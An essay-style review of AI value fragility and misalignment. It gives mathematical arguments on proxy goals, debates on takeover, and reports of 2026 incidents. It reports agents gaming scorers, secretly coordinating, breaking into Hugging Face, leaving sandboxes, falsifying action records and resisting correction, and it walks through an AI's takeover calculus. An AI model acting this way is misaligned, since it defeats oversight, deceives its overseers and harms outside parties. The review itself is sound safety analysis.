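A learned concept might match the human one in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns what happiness is from pictures of smiling people. The concept could work well as long as making people happy was the easiest way to produce smiles. An AI with molecular nanotechnology could produce far more smiles by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

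Finally, the AI might have a flaw in its willingness to accept correction. For example, it might shut down whenever people ask, but also keep them from learning anything that would make them ask. This flaw makes the others worse, because people can repair wrong weights, a missing value or a bad concept only if the AI lets them.

### Splitting a budget between two goods

A small calculation shows how much the effects of these errors differ. Suppose an AI divides a budget of 1 between two goods, a and b, and the true value to people is 0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last, and that no amount of one good can make up for having none of the other. The best split is half and half.

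Suppose the AI instead has a proxy goal, a stand-in for true value, with slightly wrong weights, 0.55 ln a + 0.45 ln b. It spends 0.55 on a and 0.45 on b, and true value falls by only about 0.005, the same loss as shrinking the budget by half a per cent and dividing it correctly. The loss is small because true value is nearly flat around its peak. The loss grows with roughly the square of the error in the weights, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

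If the proxy leaves out b, the AI maximises ln a alone and moves more and more of the budget from b to a. True value then falls without limit.

| Proxy goal | Spending on a and b | True value | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.693 | none |
| Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | −0.698 | 0.5% |
| Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.780 | 8% |
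| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.204 | 40% |
| b left out, AI stops early | 0.99 and 0.01 | −2.308 | 80% |
| b left out, AI stops later | 0.999999 and 0.000001 | −6.908 | 99.8% |

Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by only 0.01 while true value falls by 4.6. A less thorough AI would not pursue so small a gain. This is why the argument connects slight errors with very capable systems, which could find and achieve even the smallest remaining gains in proxy score.

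The example also shows that an error can look small and still lead to a very bad outcome. The proxy 0.55a + 0.45b has the same weights as the harmless one above, but it has no logarithms. A unit of budget always adds more to the proxy when the AI spends it on a, so the AI spends everything on a and b falls to zero. Although the weights are nearly correct, the result is as bad as if the proxy had left out b.

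Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at the research group Dovetail proved a general version of this in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*. They considered AIs that value everything people value and always prefer more of each good thing, but may trade one good against another at different rates than people do. They showed that if no good in an outcome can be increased without reducing another, some such AI will like that outcome best. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it trades these off, it might buy the cheapest possible ingredients and serve as many meals as it can to very dissatisfied customers.

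The unlimited loss follows from the assumption that people cannot do without b. If true value were 0.5√a + 0.5√b, an AI that ignored b would destroy only about 29 per cent of the best achievable value. The mathematics therefore does not establish how many human values are essential, like air, and how many are merely desirable, like a favourite dessert, although leaving out a single essential value is enough to ruin the outcome.

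### The general result for missing values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the problem with leaving out b also arises with more than two goods and with functions other than logarithms. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, such as health or leisure. People prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of everything. A robot gets a proxy goal that covers only some of the attributes, and it pushes its score on that goal as high as the world allows.

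If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

That state could still be tolerable if the minimum were comfortable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation must eventually push human welfare below any given level. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, so that no gain in one attribute can make up for endless losses in another. This holds, for example, when more of a good thing brings ever smaller benefits for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to reduce welfare that far.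 When both hold, neither a better-chosen proxy that still omits something nor a different optimisation method prevents this outcome.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but users have limited attention. The designers reward the system for revenue and engagement quality because these are easier to measure than well-being. Total value to people rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens when the system is rewarded for any other pair of these attributes.

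This kind of failure is hard to catch because true value rises at first. In the budget example, suppose the world starts with 0.2 spent on a and 0.8 on b. An AI that cares only about a raises true value until the split is even, then lowers it. True value is back at its starting level when a reaches 0.8, and it keeps falling after that. Somebody who tested the AI only before the split became even would conclude that the proxy works.

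The theorem describes the end result of unlimited optimisation, but not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes that the goal never changes and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that relaxing these assumptions can help. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. But somebody has to specify those attributes, and the problem arose because nobody could list everything that matters.

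They also considered a person who checks the world regularly and can update the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may destroy things for negligible gains, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, and the proxy covers whatever currently matters most per unit of resources, true value rises as long as the robot does not change the world too much between updates. This approach works only if the robot accepts the updates and acts slowly enough for people to notice what has changed.

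### When a higher score means nothing

Proxies can also fail because they are noisy measures of the right thing. The proxy score is then U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. An optimiser that searches for a very high U may find options with very high true value, or options with a large error in their favour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that which kind it finds depends on how often extreme errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

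An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A true value above 10 then turns up about once in 10²³ draws. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, an error above 10 turns up once in a thousand draws. Almost any option that scores above 10 will therefore do so because of error, and its true value will average only about 0.3 above the mean. If the optimiser accepts only scores above 100, the average falls to about 0.03 above the mean. Kwa and his co-authors proved that, in the limit, the optimiser gets no more true value than it would by choosing at random.

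If the error in a score is bell-shaped and as widely spread as the true value, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 5, but a higher score still means a better option on average. In this case, more optimisation brings more of what people want, without limit, so strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy is not always self-defeating.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. They also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, which they measure using KL divergence. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, this penalty offers little protection. With the 1/x³ errors above, a chatbot could behave as before 99,999 times out of 100,000 and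 otherwise give an answer that the reward model overrates by more than a million. Its average score would rise by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003, but its answers would be no better on average.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 passages written by a language model, and ran an automated search for strings with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, and the search found no extremely high rewards. This is mildly good news for present methods, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

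The reassuring half of the theory assumes that error is independent of true value, which Kwa and his co-authors think is false in practice. They give an example in which a proxy measures very good and very bad options exactly and is noisy only for middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling options that the proxy happens to overrate, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Something like this may explain why OpenAI researchers had earlier seen performance fall when they optimised too hard against small reward models.

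Developers could also cap the reward, which removes the extremely large rewards. But a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, so the cap can itself make the goal wrong. Premise 2 concerns a system that chooses actions and can invent new ones. Many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, and a test on chatbot answers is weak evidence about errors in judging actions that nobody has taken before.

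### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay published on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in reliable detail. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but did not mind repetition could work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Each moment would be excellent by human standards, but people who looked at the whole would think the future had been wasted.

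Yudkowsky gave other examples of the same kind. A mind might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they correspond to anything real. Its future would contain beings who feel that they have found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when neither has happened. Another mind might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and fill the universe with research that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom* he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

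He conceded that some omissions would do little harm. His argument assumes only that a few values are essential to a good future and that developers do not know which ones. He did not object to strange futures, and would welcome a galaxy of creatures nothing like people, whose lives nobody today could understand. But he argued that a varied and interesting future can come only from a mind that wants variety and interest, and that most possible goals include neither.

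Critics answer that boredom is useful because a mind that never tries anything new learns nothing, and in a changing environment it will lose to minds that try new things. Any capable AI might therefore develop something like boredom, whatever its designers put in.

A mind that seeks novelty only because it is useful will stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer justifies the time. Suppose it has a billion days and needs a thousand of them to find the best way to spend a day. The exploration is worthwhile, but the mind still spends 99.9999 per cent of its time repeating that best day. Competition could keep it exploring for longer, because rivals would keep changing the environment. In Yudkowsky's scenario, though, one AI has already beaten all its rivals, so this answer to the objection depends on the first-mover effect.

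### Whether learned values would be close enough

The AI researcher Katja Grace raised a different objection in 2019, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* The standard examples involve somebody who writes down a list of values and forgets one, but machine learning produces errors of another kind. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, and a machine that followed the description would draw faces without them. A system trained on thousands of photographs would include the nostrils, and although its faces may be slightly off, people recognise them as faces. By analogy, an AI that learned values from a vast amount of human writing would be unlikely to leave out consciousness or boredom.

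Grace also doubted that an AI with slightly wrong goals would keep control of the future forever. If AI became powerful gradually, people could modify it, change its role or build better systems. The outcome would then depend on whether they could correct errors faster than AI gained influence. She thought the result might be a future that was wonderful but not the best possible. She added that companies, governments and other forces that shape the future today are also misaligned, and that an imperfect AI might be better than them.

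This is a serious challenge to the 2006 version of premise 2. It is stronger today because language models can explain, without anyone having to specify it for them, why an eternity of one repeated experience would be dreadful.

Defenders of fragility answer that producing a typical example is easier than producing the most extreme one. An image-recognition network may classify photographs very well, but when researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of it, they tend to get patterned noise. A learned concept of a good future could likewise be accurate across the situations in its training data but give its highest score to something no person would want.

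The Dovetail work shows that good test results cannot rule out a very bad outcome. Suppose developers could guarantee that an AI's values nearly match human values almost everywhere, to within any tolerance short of perfection. Some set of values would still meet that guarantee and lead to the worst possible outcome. One example is human values with a very thin spike added, so that the worst state of the world gets the highest score. The spike covers so few states that a random check will almost never find it, but an optimiser that searches for the highest score will. The team also describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. An AI agrees with its operators about three of the settings but most prefers the fourth, which makes the trains collide.

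*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proves that such goals exist, but acknowledges that training may be unlikely to produce anything so contrived. The paper considers estimating the probability of catastrophe by treating simpler goals as more likely. But a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the paper reports that one can make the probability as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language. Evidence about real training would be needed to settle how likely catastrophe is.

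Much of this disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "slightly". Two sets of values might look almost the same to a person but be far apart in whatever terms an AI uses internally, or the reverse. Some defenders of fragility conclude that nobody should rely on a learned concept of value until there is a way to verify it. That is a sensible standard for building something dangerous, but it does not answer Grace's question about what is likely to happen, because relying on a concept that nobody can verify may still turn out well.

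A more important gap in Grace's argument is that an AI may know what people value without having those values as its goals, just as a con artist can understand honesty. Her comparison with faces shows that machines can learn a good model of human values, but for an AI to be safe, training would also have to make it act on that model. If an AI behaved well in training only to protect goals it already had, training would no longer push those goals towards human ones, and its goals might be more than slightly wrong.

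### One optimiser or many

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines when small errors in an AI's values would lead to disaster. He thinks the argument for disaster depends to some degree on extreme optimisation. A paperclip-making AI would be of little use to people even if it pursued its goal half-heartedly, but its goal is very different from theirs. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a slightly odd notion of each, would behave much like a well-aligned one in ordinary circumstances. Its behaviour would differ substantially only if it took those notions to extremes. Carlsmith also questions whether every advanced AI would do so. Its goals might have a time limit, or include rules about its own conduct as well as preferences about outcomes.

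Fragility therefore matters most directly once one agent has taken over and optimises unopposed. It does not explain why an AI would take over. If taking control were easy, even an AI with perfect values might do it to carry them out. If taking control were risky, fragility could still affect the AI's decision, because the AI might regard human values as slightly wrong too. If it rates a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a future under human control at 0.05, it has reason to try whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent. An AI that could get nearly everything it wanted from a modest share of resources might rate the human-run future at 0.99, and would need a chance above 99 per cent. Developers could lower the risk by making AIs easier to satisfy, or by making credible promises to share resources with them.

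Carlsmith does not see a strong reason to think that fragility would be less of a problem with many powerful AIs with different goals, though many people feel it would be. The AIs could strike bargains among themselves and act much like one agent with combined goals. The budget example suggests that having more AIs would help if their goals leave out different things. If one AI cares only about a, another only about b, and each controls half the budget, the result is the ideal split, even though each has a disastrous goal. If both leave out b, the second AI changes nothing. Companies train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs' goals may well leave out the same things.

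### Goals with limits, and goals that people can correct

If the danger lies in the extremes, developers could build an AI that stays away from them. One proposal is a quantiliser, which the Dovetail paper also mentions as a safer alternative to unlimited optimisation. It starts from a range of actions that people might plausibly take, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. This limits the damage from a bad proxy. Each action becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original range, so expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the AI had picked from the whole range at random. An action that no person would take has almost no chance of being chosen, however high its score.

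A hundredfold increase may be acceptable for a tiny harm, but not for a small chance of catastrophe. The AI also cannot do much that is far beyond human ability, which is what developers will be paying for. An AI that picks from the top millionth would be more useful, but the guarantee would be ten thousand times weaker. Limits on an AI can also fail to carry over to whatever it builds. An AI that only needs a good-enough result could get it by building an unlimited optimiser, unless its goal gives it some reason not to.

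Correctable goals offer a way to avoid having to get an AI's values right the first time. An AI that asks before doing anything irreversible, and accepts changes when people object, can have quite wrong values without causing a disaster. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues similarly against a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His path to safety involves controlling both what AIs want and what options they have, so that people can use the AIs' labour. On this view, an AI wouldn't need values good enough to run the universe, because people wouldn't be giving it that job.

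The reply is that the AI also has to learn to accept correction, and it could learn this slightly wrong too. An AI trained to ask permission can learn to get a yes instead, and if it is good at persuasion, it could get one for almost anything. Instrumental convergence also gives the AI a reason to resist being changed. Even so, correction has an advantage over a complete list of values, because people can reduce the error in stages. If they fix nine-tenths of the remaining error in each round, a thousandth is left after three rounds. The first version only has to be good enough to allow the second, which is easier than making it perfect, though nobody knows how much easier.

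### What self-modification adds

As in Yudkowsky's example of the pill, an AI that can redesign itself would judge each change by its present goals. In the budget example, an AI that cares only about a would reject a change that made it also care about b, because the changed version would spend half the budget on b and lower ln a by about 0.69. The AI could know that people value b and that its designers made a mistake, but neither fact would count in its calculation. It would therefore preserve an error that people could have fixed early on.

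Some goals would lead it to the opposite conclusion. If an AI aimed to do whatever its developers would want on reflection, evidence that they had forgotten b would be a good reason to start caring about it. Its motive to preserve its goal, which would also make it keep a bad goal, would then keep it willing to learn. It is therefore especially important to get such a goal approximately right, and flaws in an AI's attitude to correction are more dangerous than flaws in its weights.

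An AI that wants to keep its goal may also be unable to. An AI that edits its own code might check that the part containing its goals is unchanged, but present systems have no such part. An AI that trains a successor would face its own version of premise 2.

Small errors could then accumulate. Suppose that each generation shifts the weights in the budget example by 0.01. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and after 20 generations the weights are typically off by about 0.045, which lowers true value by only 0.004. If every shift is in the same direction, the weights reach 0.7 and 0.3 and the loss is about 0.087, about 20 times as large. Shifts in one direction are plausible, because developers and AIs will both tend to keep successors that do well on measurable tasks. A generation might also drop a value altogether, which would do much more damage than any plausible drift in weights.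 If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of dropping a value, about 18 per cent of lines of descent will have lost at least one after 20 generations.

Lock-in and drift call for opposite remedies, because people would want to change a bad goal but preserve a good one. The risk of drift could slow self-improvement, because a capable AI might refuse to build a stronger successor until it knew how to pass on its goals. That would weaken premise 1 and give the AI a reason to work on the same alignment problem that people face.

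Telmo Menezes, a computer scientist, thinks self-modification would eventually make superintelligence harmless. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), he describes a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. It gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one for each move, so a two-move solution earns 98. If the program could rewrite its scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score however the tiles were arranged. No solution could beat that, so it would have no reason to do anything more. Menezes argues that a superintelligence could get past any barrier people put in front of its scoring rule, so every designed superintelligence would eventually do this and become inert. He excludes systems that arise through evolution, because selection would favour those that keep themselves going.

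Menezes's argument depends on which rule the program uses to evaluate the rewrite. Under the original rule, changing the score while leaving the tiles in disorder is a failure, so a program that predicts this outcome solves the puzzle instead. Menezes has the program evaluate the rewrite by the new rule, which makes sense only if its goal was a high score all along. An AI with a goal about the world has the same reason to refuse this change as to refuse any other change to its goals. Some AIs could well have goals about their scores, because training rewards high scores.

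Those AIs would not necessarily be harmless either. One that wants a high score for as long as possible still has the usual reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. It would become inert only if, once it had an infinite score, it saw nothing more to gain. Menezes also accepts that the conventional dangers apply to any AI that is above human level but cannot yet get past the protection on its scoring rule. He therefore draws the odd conclusion that better protection makes the AI more dangerous, because it gives the AI longer to act on its original goal and perhaps to start an evolutionary process that would not end in inaction.

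## Misaligned behaviour in trained systems

Proofs show that a nearly right goal can lead to disaster, but they do not show how often training produces such a goal. Nobody can yet determine an AI's goals by inspecting its weights, so the evidence comes from behaviour. Researchers study how systems behave in ways their developers did not intend, how far a fault learned in one situation spreads to others, and whether further training removes it.

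Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence for misaligned, power-seeking AI in 2023, found plenty of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its instructions or rewards but defeats their purpose. In 2016, for example, OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Hadshar found no public example of an AI that sought power because its goals were misaligned, and she judged the evidence for such extreme cases concerning but inconclusive. Companies have since moved from game players to agents that can write and run code for days, and there is now far more evidence of misaligned behaviour.

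### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding exercises. In each, a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and about 6 per cent on a wider set that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

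The insecure code alone did not cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code for an educational purpose. The model apparently learned something from the examples about what kind of assistant would give such an answer, and applied it to other subjects.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect later in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. This supports premise 2, because it shows that a small, specialised fault in the training data can have broad effects. But these researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and a developer would be unlikely to add 6,000 deceptive answers by accident.

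It is also unclear whether the models acquired a new goal. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, which would mean the model had lost good behaviour it had previously learned. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked an internal pattern to a "toxic persona", a character the model could play, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Neither account describes an AI that defends its goals against change, as the argument from instrumental convergence suggests a capable system would.

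### When cheating spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more ordinary cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking is specification gaming during training, where a model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make a test pass even though the program doesn't work. The team gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks that allowed cheating.

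The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to show more deception, cooperation with criminals and sabotage in tests, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these. When the team asked it to help write a program that would detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of attempts. When asked what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers.

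The usual remedy, training on human feedback in chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned in many coding tasks where it acted as an agent. This is a real example of a learned concept that matches the human one only in familiar situations. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Betley's educational examples had also shown that the apparent meaning of a bad act matters more than the act itself. For premise 2, this is worrying because a flaw's size is a poor guide to its effects, but reassuring because a single sentence in the training instructions can prevent most of them.

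### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious public case so far began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

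ExploitGym had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. METR, which had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning, concluded that these agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, the program that decided whether they had passed, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how it worked. Early accounts differed somewhat, holding that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

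Much of this effort was pointless. The agents spent days working against a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. They could already fake the result of any task, but from their reading of a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had got it.

Of 533 agents that were active on the message board in the hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. They recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because it would help the group. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, they meant to deceive the automated scorer and not people, though a false record would mislead a human reader just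 as well.

The 1,200 agents were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, but this doesn't mean the others would have behaved better. Some had solvable tasks, and some may never have come across the board.

The incident looks in some ways like a small version of Minsky's Riemann machine. The agents had the ordinary final goal of passing a test, which gave them reasons to gain access, collect information and hide their actions. Hugging Face mattered to them only because it might hold something useful. But the agents did not fit the theory in every respect. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own runs, because the results could help others cheat. A system that valued its own survival would not do this, though one that cared about the success of the whole group might.

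### Were these failures easy to detect?

OpenAI said that the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. This is compatible with METR's account, but it does not explain how the by-product could go unnoticed for so long. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the failure while it was happening, although people could reconstruct it in great detail afterwards. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

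*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases, the first disclosed under a new OpenAI policy. One concerned the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". In another, disclosed on 18 November, an OpenAI agent whose working memory had been wiped wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, ordinary training intended to improve safety unintentionally produced a new fault.

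Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company wrote to Congress that the cause was a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic whose list Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world harm.

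Nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate from these cases. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented. The two figures probably measure different things. Even tens of thousands of episodes might be a tiny share of everything the agents did, and a count does not distinguish harmless shortcuts from break-ins.

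The companies took the problem seriously enough to delay products. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution that no particular incident had prompted. The OpenAI decision is more informative about misalignment because it followed from a test result, though the company did catch this fault before release.

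### How far developers can correct known faults

The danger from misaligned behaviour depends largely on how well developers can repair the faults they find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The models being repaired were mostly small open ones with between 2 and 7 billion weights. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to two days.

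The best method for each fault also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On seven of the faults, the agents did better than the best proposal from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

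The mitigation was only partial in some of the runs on flattery, where the full system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also found that when agents worked on a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others. A single test is a proxy goal, and several different tests are harder to pass without achieving the intended goal.

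In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it had brought that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result gives some support to the idea that each generation of AI can help to align the next, although the audit covered only the ten known faults.

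The automated researchers also sometimes cheated, and a monitor caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, but a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that the approach cannot work on a fault that nobody has built a test for. They also did not check whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks. Premise 2 is mainly about errors that nobody has noticed, so success on ten well-known ones is only moderately reassuring.

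Anthropic's own models have improved quickly on one measure that bears directly on the July incidents. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

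| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This twelvefold drop within a few months suggests that developers can train such behaviour away once they look for it. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and otherwise behaved just like Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 92 per cent of the scenarios as tests to produce the whole drop. That seems high, so some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

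### What a "low" risk means

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2, released in November, as low. Until the summer, it had called the risk very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company became less certain after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The rating depends on several claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that its models probably have little ability to act covertly, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

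Outside reviewers broadly accept that the risk is low. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's method but agreed with this conclusion. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees too in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He notes that Anthropic concedes some of its supporting claims have weakened because the new model is better at acting covertly. Anthropic considers the remaining evidence more than sufficient.

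So the rating partly reflects what present models cannot do. A model with bad goals would also be rated low risk if it had little ability to act on them secretly. Premise 2 concerns a system far beyond human ability, for which the first of Anthropic's claims would be false by definition. The argument for low risk would then depend entirely on the claims about goals, which are the hardest to check.

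### What would separate the two readings

People commonly interpret the 2026 incidents in two ways. One interpretation is that ordinary flaws in training already lead AI systems to act without permission against people who never agreed to be involved, and that more capable systems will do the same on a larger scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes roughly this view. Hindustan Times reports that he described the July attack as a significant loss of control and warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. The other interpretation is that these are local failures in systems that mostly do what people ask, and that nothing in the incidents shows a lasting wish to reshape the world. On this view, somebody set an impossible task or left a security gap, the agents pursued the task too single-mindedly, and engineers can fix both the gap and the training.

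The July facts support the second interpretation on motive, since the agents were trying to pass a test and METR found no larger plan. But the first interpretation doesn't require a larger plan, because on Yudkowsky's argument a goal like "make the scorer report a pass" would be dangerous enough in a very capable system. The second interpretation is therefore a good answer to people who see the incident as a rebellion, but a weaker one to premise 2.

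More incidents of the same kind will not settle which interpretation is right, because both predict them. If another such attack has a 90 per cent chance under one interpretation and an 80 per cent chance under the other, observing it should raise the odds in favour of the first by only an eighth.

A better test would check whether a model steers towards the same outcome whatever its starting point. Researchers could put the same models into many unrelated situations, and vary whether the task is possible, whether it is scored, and whether the model could gain money, access or computing power by breaking a rule. If the failures are local, misbehaviour should mostly disappear when the task is solvable or when cheating doesn't improve the score. A model with a lasting goal of its own should keep pursuing the same things across unrelated tasks, even at the expense of a lower score. A model might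 also fall between these cases, with no interest in power for its own sake but a tendency, in every setting, to try to satisfy whatever is judging it by any means it can find. Such a stable proxy goal would be worrying in a much more capable system.

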